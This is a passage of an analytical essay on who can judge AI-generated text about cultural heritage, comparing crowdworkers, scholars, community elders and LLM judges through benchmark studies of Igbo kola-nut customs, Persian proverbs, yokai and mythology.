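# Who is qualified to evaluate AI outputs about cultural heritage

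## What is there to judge when a model writes about heritage, and who might judge it?

Language models generate text from patterns in a very large body of writing. People ask them about folktales, shrines, wedding customs and old buildings much as they would consult an encyclopedia. The models answer fluently whether or not they have a sound basis for what they say, so someone has to judge their answers. This is difficult for cultural heritage because much of the knowledge exists only in speech and habit, and because some communities have firm rules about who may hear what.

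Tangible heritage consists of things people can visit or handle, such as temples, statues and manuscripts. One example is the Greek kouros, a statue of a standing nude youth, dating from roughly 600 to 470 BCE. For *AI, Cultural Heritage, and Bias*, Foka and Griffin (2024) asked an image generator for a kouros and got one figure that appeared to be female and another in what looked like a Corinthian helmet. Image generators have changed since then, but a specialist can still catch such mistakes by comparing the picture with surviving kouroi, which have the left leg forward and the fists clenched at the sides.

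Intangible heritage has no such object behind it. The standard definition comes from a 2003 UNESCO treaty. According to UNESCO's *Basic Texts of the 2003 Convention* (2018), intangible heritage means the practices, expressions, knowledge and skills that communities "recognize as part of their cultural heritage" and constantly recreate. One example is the Ijele masquerade of the Igbo people of southeastern Nigeria, which has a masked figure up to 15 feet tall. UNESCO added it to its list in 2009, according to *Intangible Cultural Heritage*, from Nigeria's culture ministry. A checker therefore has no fixed original to compare an account with. An account that was right for a village in 1950 may be wrong for the same village now, or for the next village at either date.

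In practice the two kinds overlap, and ICOMOS, the international council for monuments and sites, treats them as inseparable. Kanu and Ogbunkwu (2024), in *Appraisal of Ọjị as the Epicenter of Hospitality in Igbo Cosmology*, describe the carved wooden bowl in which Igbo hosts present kola nuts to their guests. A museum cataloguer can measure the bowl, but would find it harder to learn from the object alone that nobody may keep it among the kitchen dishes.

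### Right, and fit to say

A statement about heritage can be inaccurate, inappropriate, both or neither. Accuracy is whether the statement is true of the practice, object or story it describes. Appropriateness is whether, by the community's own standards, anyone should make it in this way to this audience.

| | Breaks no rule and gives no offence | Breaks a rule or gives offence |
|---|---|---|
| True | True and fit to say: a correct account of how a host welcomes guests | True but restricted: a correct account of a rite that only initiated members may hear about |
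| False | False but inoffensive: a pleasant proverb that the model made up and credited to a real village | False and offensive: an invented cruelty pinned on a real funeral custom |

Ordinary fact-checking works well enough for a correct description of a welcome or an invented act of cruelty. It works badly for restricted knowledge, where a more accurate answer does more harm. Under a UNESCO provision, states should open up access to heritage "while respecting customary practices governing access to specific aspects" of it. The made-up proverb is a different problem. It insults nobody, so nobody complains, and the next person to write about the village may copy it.

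"Qualified" can likewise refer to competence, the ability to tell a right statement from a wrong one, or to standing, the right to decide whether and how others describe a heritage. A foreign anthropologist with twenty years of fieldwork may have a great deal of competence but no standing. A teenager whose parents left the village before she was born may have a fair claim to standing without knowing the village's rites.

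Under the 2003 convention, UNESCO's committee may consult private persons "with recognized competence" in the field, while member states must try to involve, as widely as possible, the communities that create, maintain and transmit the heritage. According to Navarchivo, a heritage website, folklorists, musicologists and ethnologists had spent centuries cataloguing other people's traditions before the convention gave communities the role of valuing them. A later set of ethical principles states more bluntly, in the wording that China Daily (2015) printed, that each community should assess the value of its own heritage and that outsiders should not pass judgement on its value or worth. UNESCO's committee endorsed these principles in December 2015, according to Chao in *UNESCO's Ethical Principles for Safeguarding Intangible Cultural Heritage*.

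That principle concerns value, and reading it as covering facts would be a stretch. If a local guide dates a shrine two centuries too early, a historian who corrects the date has not judged what the shrine is worth. These documents also have little force over software. The convention binds only the states that joined it, often only to "endeavour", and AI companies are not parties to it. For now, a community's claim to a say in what a model writes is mostly moral, though it has good international backing.

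### The judges

Crowdworkers are workers whom a platform or contractor pays per task or per hour. Recruiters usually choose them by country or language, without asking what they know about a particular tradition. Domain scholars, such as folklorists, archaeologists or anthropologists, have trained in the study of the heritage concerned and may or may not belong to the source community. The source community is the people whose heritage it is and who practise it or pass it on. A community panel is a group of its members who judge outputs together or individually. An LLM judge is a language model that developers can use to score or check another model's output.

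One person can fill several of these roles. Eze (2022), in *The Cosmology of Kola Nut (Oji-Igbo)*, writes as a traditional ruler from the Nsukka area of southeastern Nigeria and cites academic papers for the customs of his own people. A crowdworker may be an Igbo grandmother who has watched kola nuts being broken many times, but the platform has no record of that experience.

### A kola nut with five lobes

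The kola nut is the bitter, caffeine-rich seed of a West African tree. An Igbo host offers it to guests before anything else. *The Historical Significance and Role of the Kola Nut among the Igbo* (Unya, 2021) describes how the oldest man present prays over the nut before everyone takes a piece. The nut of *Cola acuminata*, the species the Igbo use in ritual, splits into several lobes, and people read their number as an omen.

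In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) include this custom in CAB-Igbo, a benchmark consisting of a fixed set of 296 test questions on Igbo life. They tested mostly small or older models, which could pick out the right answers far more often than they could explain them. One question asks how the family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five lobes. The paper doesn't print the answer that the benchmark counts as correct, but the literature on the kola nut leaves little doubt about the main interpretation.

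Unya calls the five-lobed nut *oji omumu*, the kola nut of increase, and lists its meanings as procreation, prosperity, protection and good luck. Kanu and Ogbunkwu use the same name and add that newly married couples, expectant mothers and farmers who have just planted are keen to eat from it. Isidienu, in *The Lessons of Kola Nut in Searching for Nigeria's Unity*, lists procreation, wealth and good tidings. Okoloye and Enemuo (2019), in *Symbolic Importance of Kola Nut in Igbo World-View*, also report fertility and luck, but cite the scholar Opata, who took five lobes to stand for the power of being many. These readings are compatible, since a large family is one way of being many.

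This confirmation is weaker than it looks, because Eze explains the five-lobed nut in nearly the same words as Unya, and several of these papers draw on the same few earlier writers. Still, none of these papers describes five lobes as a bad sign.

With other numbers the agreement frays:

- Two lobes: Eze reports that people in some areas throw the nut away, while in others the eldest eats it after performing sacrifices.
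- Three lobes: Okoloye and Enemuo find that many areas take it as a sign of fertility and others as a sign of achievement.
- Six lobes: for Unya this is a covenant with the ancestors and a mark of extreme blessing. For Isidienu it is bad luck, in an article which also maintains that the kola nut means the same thing all over Igboland.

In USC Digital Folklore Archives' *Kola Nut Offering*, an informant describing a marriage rite associates a nut that breaks into four lobes with luck and "lots of babies." Okoloye and Enemuo likewise report that four lobes at a marriage ceremony, two male and two female, promise the couple sons and daughters. A rater who had learned only that five lobes mean babies would mark the informant wrong.

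Uzor and colleagues told their question writers to avoid customs that vary by region and so have several valid answers, and native speakers revised or removed items they could not agree on. A question about the five-lobed nut could pass these checks, but one about the six-lobed nut probably could not, so a benchmark built this way will mostly test the settled parts of a tradition.

Suppose a model answers that the family takes the five-lobed nut as *oji omumu*, a sign of children and prosperity. It then adds, without any basis, that the host must bury the fifth lobe beside the door. A crowdworker, a scholar and an Igbo elder each read the answer.

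The crowdworker, say a Nigerian who is not Igbo, can tell that the answer is readable, polite and relevant. A web search will support the first half of it. BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, reports that five lobes stand for fertility and wealth, and Okwuid's *The Symbolism of Kola Nut in Igbo Cosmology* (2023), a page on a popular website, lists prosperity and completeness. The search will probably find nothing about the buried lobe, but that proves little about a custom that people pass on by word of mouth. A worker with a few minutes per task has some reason to accept the detail, since the rest checked out.

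A scholar of Igbo religion can do more to check the claim that a lobe is buried. She can search the ethnographies and find no mention of it, and she may recognise a similar custom that the model could have garbled. Unya writes that when a nut has six lobes, people throw the smallest one to the ancestors. She can also judge whether Opata's reading deserves a mention. But she cannot rule out from books alone that some village does bury a lobe, and her training does not entitle her to decide whether a family would want its prayers described to strangers.

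The elder has prayed over kola nuts for decades. He knows at once whether anyone in his town buries a lobe by the door, whether people there actually say *oji omumu*, and whether the answer sounds respectful or faintly ridiculous. He would also be the one to object if part of the rite were not for outsiders. He is less reliable about towns where he has never attended the rite, as the disagreements over two and three lobes suggest. He could honestly reject a practice that is ordinary fifty miles away.

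### How a judgement turns into data

Developers turn these readers' opinions into labels or numbers before they reach a model. Four terms for this come up often.

Preference labelling means showing a person two answers to the same question and recording which one they prefer, usually over many thousands of pairs, to train the model towards the preferred kind. If the crowdworker compares the kola-nut answer with the buried lobe to a plainer one without it, the label in its simplest form records which answer they chose, but not whether the lobe affected the choice. There may be very little preference data for Igbo. *IlùBench*, a benchmark project covering Nigerian languages, makes the unreviewed claim that no structured preference data on culturally grounded reasoning exists for any African language.

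Developers train a separate model, called a reward model, on those labels to predict which answer raters would choose. It scores new answers so that training can continue without a person reading every output. The reward model cannot learn from the raters what they systematically overlooked.

A rubric is a written list of criteria that a judge uses to score an output. Uzor and colleagues used one with four criteria, each worth 0 to 2 points: epistemic fidelity (factual and cultural accuracy), representational richness (depth), linguistic quality, and pragmatic proficiency (suitability to the context). The answer with the buried lobe would plausibly get 1 for fidelity, because it is partly accurate, and 2 for language. None of the criteria covers whether the community permits the information to be shared, so a fluent and correct disclosure of restricted knowledge could score full marks.

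Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. If *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of items on which they agree and *p*<sub>e</sub> the share on which they would agree by luck, given how often each uses each mark, then

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

so that 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Take two raters who each mark 90 of 100 answers wrong and 10 right. By luck alone they would agree on 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If they do agree on 82, kappa is 0, for all that 82% sounds respectable; if they agree on 92, kappa is about 0.56.

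Correcting for chance agreement matters a good deal for heritage, where a strict judge may fail nearly everything. Uzor and colleagues compared one Igbo linguist's scores with those of an LLM judge, Google's older Gemini 2.0 Flash, using a weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. Kappa was 0.833 for linguistic quality. For epistemic fidelity, the two gave identical scores to about 60% of answers, but kappa was only 0.112 because the linguist gave almost every answer a zero and the LLM judge's scores were much higher overall. With only one linguist, kappa cannot show whether the linguist or the LLM judge was right about any given custom.

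## What do models invent about folklore and ritual, and when is a detail an error rather than a variant?

Models give real folk rites the wrong meaning, or they invent proverbs and taboos. Inventions are harder to check because folklore exists in different versions, and a custom that no book records may still exist in some village.

### Choosing an answer and explaining it

Uzor and colleagues drew their 296 questions from community sources in two Igbo states, Imo and Ebonyi, and asked eight models each one in two formats. The multiple-choice format offered four answers, while the open format required the model to explain the custom in two to four sentences. One question asks why a family may bury a child without mourning rites, and the answer involves the *ogbanje*, a spirit child who dies young and comes back. The linguist scored 1,415 open answers, in English and Igbo, to 59 of the questions.

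On those 59 questions, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, picked the right option 87.0% of the time and gave a fully correct explanation 2.3% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with 97.2% on options and 26.0% on explanations. No other model got above 4.5% on explanations.

Some of this gap comes from easy multiple-choice questions. For a proverb about sharing with the extended family before the household, one wrong option recommended equal individual portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism." A reader who has never heard an Igbo proverb could rule that out. LLaMA 3 8B Lite, the weakest of the eight models on open answers, chose correctly 96.8% of the time in English.

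The open answers were much worse. The linguist could attach several error labels to each one, and Uzor and colleagues took the first label as the main verdict. For English prompts, that label was "hallucination" for 93% of answers, and only 4% were correct. In Igbo, the smaller models often stopped making sense and repeated the same phrase over and over. Gemini was the exception, with its average accuracy score rising from 0.24 out of 2 in English to 0.78 when both the instructions and the question were in Igbo.

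The 93% includes wrong answers as well as invented ones. The rubric gives both a zero, and the "hallucination" label seems to cover both. Uzor and colleagues mention invention in one case, reporting that AfriqueQwen, a model with extra training on African languages, made up social labels and gave rites the wrong meanings.

There are other reasons to treat the scores with caution. The guidelines told annotators to give the lower score whenever they hesitated between two. The linguist also gave each answer the same score for depth as for accuracy. Uzor and colleagues argue that an inaccurate answer cannot be deep. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why no answer scored higher for accuracy than for depth. It looks more as if the linguist made one judgement and entered it twice. Nobody else scored the answers, so the linguist could have marked a real practice as a hallucination because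 it came from a part of Igboland they did not know.

The LLM judge's scores are a weak check on the linguist's. The judge gave the other seven models an average of 0.57 for accuracy, where the linguist gave 0.05, but the judge was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had itself fully explained only about a quarter of these customs. On most answers, the linguist is more likely to be right. Even if the linguist was far too strict and half of the failed English answers were fine, nearly half of all the English answers would still be wrong.

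### Proverbs that nobody says

*FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) measured invention more directly, using Persian idioms and proverbs. It tested six models, mostly from 2025, on three tasks with 200 items each: supplying a real Persian expression for a given meaning, judging whether a made-up expression was genuine, and finding the Persian equivalent of an English expression. Two native speakers labelled the answers to the first and last tasks, and a third settled disagreements.

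| Model | Invented an expression when given a meaning | Accepted a fake as genuine (average of two wordings) | Invented an expression when translating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20.5% | 14.5% | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 61.75% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27% | 21% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42% | 33.25% | 62% |
| Gemma3-27B | 39.5% | 83.25% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.5% | 20.75% | 94% |

When Hosseini and colleagues asked for the idiom for someone who thinks himself superior, one model produced "a mouse in a haystack." The real expression compares such a person to a special thread that is spun separately.

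Claude invented the fewest expressions when given a meaning, but it accepted most of the fake ones. Qwen did the reverse. A model that rarely invents expressions may therefore be a poor choice for checking other models' output. The translation figures overstate how much the models invented, because Hosseini and colleagues also counted word-for-word translations as inventions.

The fake-spotting task has a more serious gap because it contains only fakes. A model that rejected every expression would get a perfect score, even if it would also reject real proverbs. For heritage, rejecting real traditions matters as much as accepting fake ones, since a judge who rejects whatever looks unfamiliar will reject the rarest traditions first.

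Some of the fakes are also very close to real sayings. Hosseini and colleagues made one by changing "moon" to "sun" in the Persian saying "The moon won't stay behind the clouds." Two annotators confirmed that none of the fakes appears in dictionaries or natural usage. They could easily check dictionaries, but they couldn't know what every Persian-speaking family says. If people in one region turned out to say "sun," this fake would be a variant.

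When models had to supply an expression for a given meaning, the two human annotators agreed fairly well, giving the same label to between 83.5% and 94% of answers, with kappa between 0.58 and 0.84 depending on the model. Agreement was highest for Qwen, the worst performer, and Hosseini and colleagues think this is because crude fakes are easier to spot. But Qwen also had the lowest kappa, so much of that agreement may be due to chance. LLM judges with web search did worse than the second annotator. Their kappa with the human labels ranged from 0.06 to 0.60, and GPT-4.1 often labelled a made-up phrase as a real proverb with the wrong meaning.

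An error is easier to tell from a variant when there is a fixed text. One model produced the line "The teacher's beating is better than the father's love." The original line, from the *Golestan* by the thirteenth-century poet Saadi, refers to the teacher's strictness. The model's version is wrong as a quotation of Saadi, even if people say it that way at home.

Religious scripture also provides a fixed text to check against, so an expert can look up whether a verse quoted by a model is in the Qur'an. For *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), experts checked 1,000 answers on Islamic knowledge from a small Arabic model and found errors in 497. They failed an answer if a supporting detail was false, even when the main point was right, and they marked the exact words at fault. The same marking would suit the kola-nut answer with the buried lobe. The first half of that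 answer is fine, but there is no fixed text for checking the second half.

### Monsters, gods and answer keys

In *Do Large Language Models Know Folktales?*, Tsutsumi and Jinnai (2025) tested 31 models on 809 four-option questions about yokai, the monsters, spirits and strange happenings of Japanese folktales. GPT-4o wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles, and people then removed those without a supporting reference. For one question, models had to pick the day on which the yokai Ippondatara is most likely to appear. The answer is December 20, which nobody could work out from the name.

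The best models answered about 64% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. They included GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but both were used to build the test, so Tsutsumi and Jinnai list their scores only for reference. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did equally well without that advantage.

These scores provide little evidence about invention, because the model only has to choose an answer. They may even slightly reward guessing. GPT-4o marked the answers, and its instructions included an example, counted as correct, in which a model admits that it can find nothing about a yokai and then guesses correctly. A model that admitted ignorance and stopped there would have scored nothing.

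Newer models show the same gap between choosing the right answer and producing it. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) tested 18 open models, including Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, on who fills 27 roles, such as sun god, in ten mythologies. On average, the models picked the right name from about ten options 67% of the time and produced it without options 26% of the time. The largest Gemma 4 model scored 95% and 43%. In the study *TALES* (2025), models likewise misrepresented local cultures in stories about India but answered questions about the same cultures surprisingly well.

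Many of the wrong names were real figures from the right mythology, so they were mix-ups rather than inventions. Chelombitko and colleagues worded each question in five ways. When a model got all five wrong, its answers rarely matched, sharing a first word only 1.1% of the time. As a quick check, an evaluator can ask a model the same thing several times and distrust any detail that keeps changing, though a detail that stays the same may still be wrong.

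The answer key gives Thor as the supreme sky god of the Norse, following Stith Thompson's *Motif-Index of Folk-Literature*, a large catalogue of elements that recur in the world's tales. Chelombitko and colleagues say in a footnote that the chief sky god is really Odin, but a model that answered "Odin" would apparently have been marked wrong. They also left out of the scoring four cases where a mythology has no figure for the role, such as a thief of fire in Mesopotamia. Scoring them would have been useful, because a model that names a Mesopotamian fire thief has either made him up or borrowed him from the Greeks.

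For *Which India Survives Translation?*, Rathore (2026) had Claude Sonnet and Gemini retell three Indian traditions, including the epic of Pabuji, which priests in Rajasthan sing in front of a painted scroll. Rathore used software rather than human judges to measure how close 54 short retellings came to translated originals. On average, the retellings of each tradition were closer to that tradition's originals than to those of the other two.

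This kind of measurement can't distinguish an invention from a variant. A made-up episode that mentions Pabuji and the desert of Marwar could score well. Rathore himself treats the high Rajasthani scores with caution because the same names recur in the prompts and the originals. A real version by another singer might score badly, since the comparison used only 11 passages of the epic. Retellings also scored much lower when the prompt was in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali, but this may have more to do with the language than the story, because the originals were in English translation and the software works mainly with English.

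Most of these studies dealt with variation before testing began. Uzor and colleagues changed or removed questions on which native speakers disagreed, and Bekhouche and colleagues did the same with questions that had several defensible answers. Tsutsumi and Jinnai asked what people "often" say about a yokai. Chelombitko and colleagues followed the scholarly consensus on disputed gods. A benchmark needs an answer key, so these choices make sense. But someone checking a model's free text can't choose the questions, and the text may well be about a custom on which two villages disagree.

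### Variants, fakelore and invented traditions

The folklorist Alan Dundes regarded variation as part of what makes something folklore. In *Holy Writ as Oral Lit* (1999), he looked for items that exist in more than one telling, with differences between the tellings. He applied this test to the Bible, which has two versions each of the Ten Commandments and the Lord's Prayer. If Dundes is right, an evaluator who marks every departure from a reference text as an error will reject a good deal of genuine folklore.

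Variation has limits. *Large language models for folktale type automation based on motifs* (2025) describes how one school of folklorists sorted tales into types by shared motifs. A story can lack the glass slipper and still be *Cinderella*. So an evaluator could ask whether an unfamiliar version at least follows the usual pattern for its tale type.

Language models are good at following patterns. The models had more trouble with the fake Persian proverbs that imitated the structure of a proverb than with those that changed one word. A detail that fits the tradition may be a real variant, or it may fit because the model has produced something typical.

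Richard Dorson, another American folklorist, coined the word "fakelore" in a 1950 magazine article, *Folklore and Fake Lore*, for writing that an author or publisher passes off as genuine folklore. One target was Paul Bunyan, the giant lumberjack. Loggers had told a few stories about him in their camps, but advertisers and popular authors wrote most of his adventures. Dorson objected to presenting invented tales as oral tradition, not to writing them, and he wanted collectors to go into the field and record who told what.

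A model that makes up a saying and calls it "an old Igbo proverb" is producing fakelore in much this sense, although nobody intends to deceive. The claim about its origin is false even if the saying is charming.

But the line between folklore and fakelore is blurry. In a 1985 article on nationalism and fakelore, Dundes grouped the Brothers Grimm and the *Kalevala*, Finland's national epic, with Paul Bunyan. Elias Lönnrot compiled the *Kalevala* in the nineteenth century from songs that he and others had collected, but he rearranged them and added lines of his own. Dundes thought his colleagues should keep such works and study why people had taken them to heart. Few Finns would find it strange that Chelombitko and colleagues list the *Kalevala* among their primary texts.

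*The Invention of Tradition* (1983), edited by the historians Eric Hobsbawm and Terence Ranger, collects essays on rituals and other practices that look ancient but are not. Hobsbawm writes in the introduction that the continuity these practices claim with the past is largely fictitious. In one chapter, Hugh Trevor-Roper argues that the separate tartans of the Scottish clans date mostly from the early nineteenth century. Scots still wear them at weddings, so a model that describes this custom has not made it up.

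Ranger's own chapter describes how colonial officials in Africa wrote down loose and changeable customs as fixed "customary law," often on the word of older men who stood to gain by it. A record from 1920 can therefore contain a rule that was invented when it was written down, which should worry anyone who relies on old books. Ranger later preferred the word "imagination" because "invention" gave too little credit to the Africans who had argued over these customs and reshaped them.

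### A test for a doubtful detail

What an evaluator can reasonably ask is whether any tradition-bearer or dated record holds this version, and for which place and group. In practice this takes a few steps:

1. Write down the claim by itself, with its scope. "The Igbo bury the fifth lobe" claims far more than "some families in one town bury it."
2. Look for a holder. This can be a person who performs the custom or tells the tale, or a record with a date and a place. Records from before late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, are unlikely to be copies of a chatbot's answer. Later web pages might be.
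3. Compare the holder's place and group with the scope of the claim.
4. Check any claim about age separately. "People do this" and "people have always done this" need different evidence.

One tradition holder's word is weak evidence for a variant, since people misremember and some enjoy teasing outsiders. By Dundes's standard, at least one other holder should know it. That person should also be independent of the first. Papers that copy the same earlier writer count as one source, as in the kola-nut literature.

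It is harder to know what to conclude when no holder turns up. Let *p* be the chance, before any search, that the detail is real, and *d* the chance that the search would find it if it were. Assume that the search never finds a holder for an invented detail. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that the detail is real is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose that *p* is 0.5. A search is powerful for yokai because Japan's National Diet Library has about 10,800 non-digital books and articles on them, as well as thousands of digital records. If *d* is 0.9, a failed search lowers the chance to 9%. For a custom passed on by word of mouth in one Igbo town, *d* might be 0.2, and a failed search lowers the chance only to 44%. All of these inputs are guesses, but a failed search is much stronger evidence against a claim about yokai than against one about the town's custom.

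The starting value *p* depends on the source of the claim. When an elder describes what his own town does, *p* might be 0.95, and a failed search with *d* at 0.2 lowers it only to 94%. For a model with a record like those in the Igbo study, *p* might be 0.1, and the same search lowers it to 8%. This is why a folklorist can record a villager's odd version as a variant, while an evaluator should not accept the same words from a model. The model is at best repeating a holder of the tradition, such as the villager, and it usually can't identify that person.

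An evaluator who demands a holder for every custom will sometimes strike out a real one from a rare tradition, which the model may have picked up from a single obscure thesis. Little is lost if the evaluator keeps the removed detail on a list to ask the next elder about. Leaving an invented custom in an answer that thousands of people may read seems worse to me than omitting a real one for a while.

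The evaluator needs a mark besides right and wrong for details that the sources neither confirm nor rule out. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), which compared models with expert coders on written accounts of rituals, kept "Not Reported" as an option for features where the experts had used it. An ethnographer may have heard singing at a ritual and not mentioned it. Likewise, an elder who declines to talk about a rite may be protecting restricted knowledge, not denying that the rite exists, so the evaluator should record only that he declined.

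The test only works on facts, so it won't catch a thick error, where every statement is plausible but a local reader still finds the tone or emphasis wrong.

### Trying the test on three details

The first claim is that the host "must" bury the fifth lobe beside the door. The model's output names no town or family, so the claim covers all Igbo hosts. None of the papers on the kola nut describes this, so the evaluator would ask elders from a few different areas. One elder who has never seen it done is enough to show that the rule isn't general and the "must" is wrong. If none of them has heard of it, the evaluator marks the detail as having no known holder and removes it, even though she can't rule out that some Igbo family has buried a lobe.

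Suppose a model writes that the eldest man eats the two-lobed nut after performing sacrifices. An evaluator from a town where people throw such nuts away would be inclined to mark this as an error. But the traditional ruler Eze reported both customs in 2022, each for different areas, so the model's version is a recorded variant. If the model attributes the custom to the Igbo in general, the evaluator should narrow the claim to "in some areas the eldest eats it." If the model had named a particular town, somebody would have to ask people there what they do with the nut.

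Yokai are a good example of an invention that people have adopted. In 1776 the artist Sekien Toriyama published a picture book that gave each yokai its own distinct features, and many present-day descriptions follow him. The manga artist Shigeru Mizuki revived the yokai after the war, drawing on both folktales and old prints. In the references behind Tsutsumi and Jinnai's questions, Mizuki's work appears 123 times and the folklorist Kunio Yanagita's 67 times. If a model describes a yokai with a feature that began in Toriyama's book, and people in Japan now tell it that way, the description is correct. If the model adds that villagers have told it that way since ancient times, the addition is wrong, and the date of the book is good evidence against it.

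The same reasoning would apply to a custom that a chatbot made up. If a family near Nsukka read about the buried lobe and tried it at a wedding, and within ten years half the town was burying lobes, the custom would have holders, a place and a starting date. An evaluator would have to accept it as a custom of that town, but still fail any answer that called it ancient.

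## What can crowdworkers judge, and what do they miss?

Developers who want human judgements on cultural content often use crowdworkers, because a platform can quickly supply dozens of people from one country. But recruiters rarely know which of them practise the customs that a model describes.

### How recruiters choose them

Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *CulturalFrames*, used the platform Prolific to recruit people from ten countries to rate AI-generated pictures of local customs. Raters had to be nationals who were born in the country, had spent most of their first 18 years there and still lived there. The only exception was for China, where the study relaxed the residence requirement to get enough raters. These criteria are stricter than a filter on country or language alone, but they don't test what a person knows about any particular rite, tale or craft.

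Language filters are looser. Screening only for native French, for example, would treat a Parisian and a Québécois as equally qualified. *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026) had 39 native speakers of English, French or Chinese judge cultural references in AI-written stories. The raters also had to pass a comprehension check, complete three training items with feedback and answer an attention check. Such checks catch careless workers, but a careful worker who has never seen the custom can still pass them.

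Platforms also let recruiters filter workers by self-declared ethnicity and by approval rate, the share of a worker's past tasks that clients accepted. Someone who ticks "Igbo" may have grown up in London and never watched an elder break a kola nut. A client who doesn't know this rite won't know to reject a wrong answer about it, so a worker could be wrong about folklore for years and keep a perfect approval rate.

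*DIWALI* (2025), which tests how well models adapt texts to India, used evaluators from different sub-regions of the country. Evaluators chosen by region should judge regional food and dress better than those chosen only by country, but they may not know a rite that belongs to a single caste, temple or family.

Some arithmetic shows where these filters are good enough. If a share *k* of the people who pass the filter know a custom, the chance that at least one of *n* raters knows it is

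1 − (1 − *k*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose 80% of a country's adults know what people eat at a national festival. A random panel of three raters then has a 99% chance of including someone who knows. If one adult in a thousand knows a town's funeral rite, the chance is only 0.3%, and a majority vote could still overrule the rater who knows.

### Ten experts for 188 countries

Annotators are sometimes called experts when they may have little relevant expertise. In *CultureVLM*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a test of how well models understand pictures of cultural objects and events from 188 countries and regions, and hired ten "expert annotators" through a contractor to check it. The annotators were 20 to 36 years old and had at least a bachelor's degree, in subjects such as education, history, public relations and computer science.

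There was about one expert for every 19 countries. Two annotators labelled each item and a third verified it, so if they shared the 31,382 test questions evenly, each person handled about 9,400. The examples in the paper include Peking opera, Florence Cathedral and a Buddhist monument in Laos. It's unlikely that any annotator was an expert in all three. Liu and colleagues told the annotators to use their own experience and also to check the results with Google and other search engines. For most countries, the annotators probably relied mainly on what they found online.

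The annotators judged 96.5% of the cultural-knowledge questions and answers correct, which Liu and colleagues call surprising and a promising sign for automated annotation. But GPT-4o had extracted the concepts from Wikipedia articles and then written the questions, so when annotators checked these against the web, they mostly tested whether GPT-4o agreed with the web.

Crowdworkers can judge claims about a famous building, since anyone can confirm that Brunelleschi engineered the dome of Florence Cathedral. An expert would have been most useful for obscure traditions, but Liu and colleagues removed these by keeping only concepts that appeared at least twice in the Wikipedia articles for their country.

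One multiple-choice question asks what a visitor would most likely see at the festival of Pha That Luang, a monument in Laos. The expected answer is a parade with traditional music and dance. An annotator who searched the web would find no reason to object, but a Lao Buddhist might wonder why none of the four options mentions giving alms to the monks.

Other projects also send raters to the web. *Culture In a Frame* (2025), a test based on comics, instructed its five annotators to look up elements of unfamiliar cultures on Wikipedia. All five were from Asian countries, while one of the test's examples includes a Brazilian dancer. Three were graduate students in culture-related research, who reviewed the others' work. In *ExCAM* (2026), a study of automatic measures of cultural awareness, raters double-checked unfamiliar cultures in "reliable online sources." That was easier to defend, because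 the raters also had the correct answers from the original datasets and only had to confirm that the errors the researchers had introduced were really errors.

### When a search misleads

The earlier calculation about failed searches assumed that a search never finds support for an invented detail, but on the web it sometimes does. Let *a* be the chance that a worker finds a supporting page if the detail is true, and *b* the chance if it is false. Finding such a page multiplies the odds that the detail is true by *a*/*b*. The table starts from even odds and uses made-up but plausible values.

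| Kind of detail | *a* | *b* | Chance that it is true once a page supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The architect of a famous cathedral | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% |
| A popular belief that websites copy from one another | 0.60 | 0.50 | 55% |
| A custom of one town, passed on by word of mouth | 0.10 | 0.05 | 67% |

In the second row, the page and the model aren't independent. Models learn from the web, so when a model repeats a false claim, the claim often came from a web page. The worker finds that page and treats it as independent confirmation. The worker makes the same mistake if a chatbot wrote the page.

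A search for the town's custom will usually find nothing, and any page it does find may describe another town. Unya and Isidienu disagree about the six-lobed kola nut, so an answer about it would pass or fail depending on whose article came up first.

A successful search makes things worse when the knowledge is restricted. Suppose a model describes a rite that only initiates may hear about, and a crowdworker finds the same description on a traveller's blog. She correctly marks the answer as accurate. But the traveller may have broken the community's rules by publishing the description, and the worker would not learn that from her search.

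### What raters from the right country notice

*CulturalFrames* illustrates what crowdworkers can do under a strict country filter, although it concerns images rather than text. Nayak and colleagues began with statements about family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and festivals from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource based on community interviews. GPT-4o turned these into short descriptions of scenes, and the researchers kept each one only if at least two of three local raters recognized it as something they might see in their culture.

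Four image generators from 2024 and 2025 produced 3,637 pictures from the remaining 983 descriptions. Three raters from the country shown scored each picture, for a total of 10,911 ratings. A score of 1 meant a good match with the description, 0.5 a partial match and 0 a poor one. Raters who gave less than 1 had to say whether the problem was with something the description stated or something the culture implied, such as the sacred fire at a Hindu wedding.

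Raters gave less than full marks 44% of the time. Nayak and colleagues describe this as the rate at which models miss cultural expectations, but it includes partial matches. Of these lower scores, 68% involved a stated element and 49% an implied one, with some involving both. Raters therefore needed little cultural knowledge to spot many of the faults. For example, German raters complained that they could barely see a hug between two friends, and Canadian raters complained that there was hardly a queue outside the shop.

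Agreement was low. Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works with any number of raters, was 0.32 for how well the picture matched the description. Some of the disagreement was about how severely to score. Two Chinese raters agreed that a picture didn't show the porridge that people eat at the Laba festival, but one gave it 0 and the other 0.5.

In a small number of cases, raters found different faults in the same picture:

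- **A Zulu ceremony in South Africa.** One rater said that the men should be wearing animal hide. Another said that neither the clothing nor the scenery looked like KwaZulu-Natal.
- **A Good Friday meal in Brazil.** One rater thought the fish looked raw. Another saw no sign that the family was Brazilian and thought they looked Asian.
- **Sikh children in an Indian classroom.** One rater thought the children looked foreign. Another objected that Sikh girls don't wear turbans.

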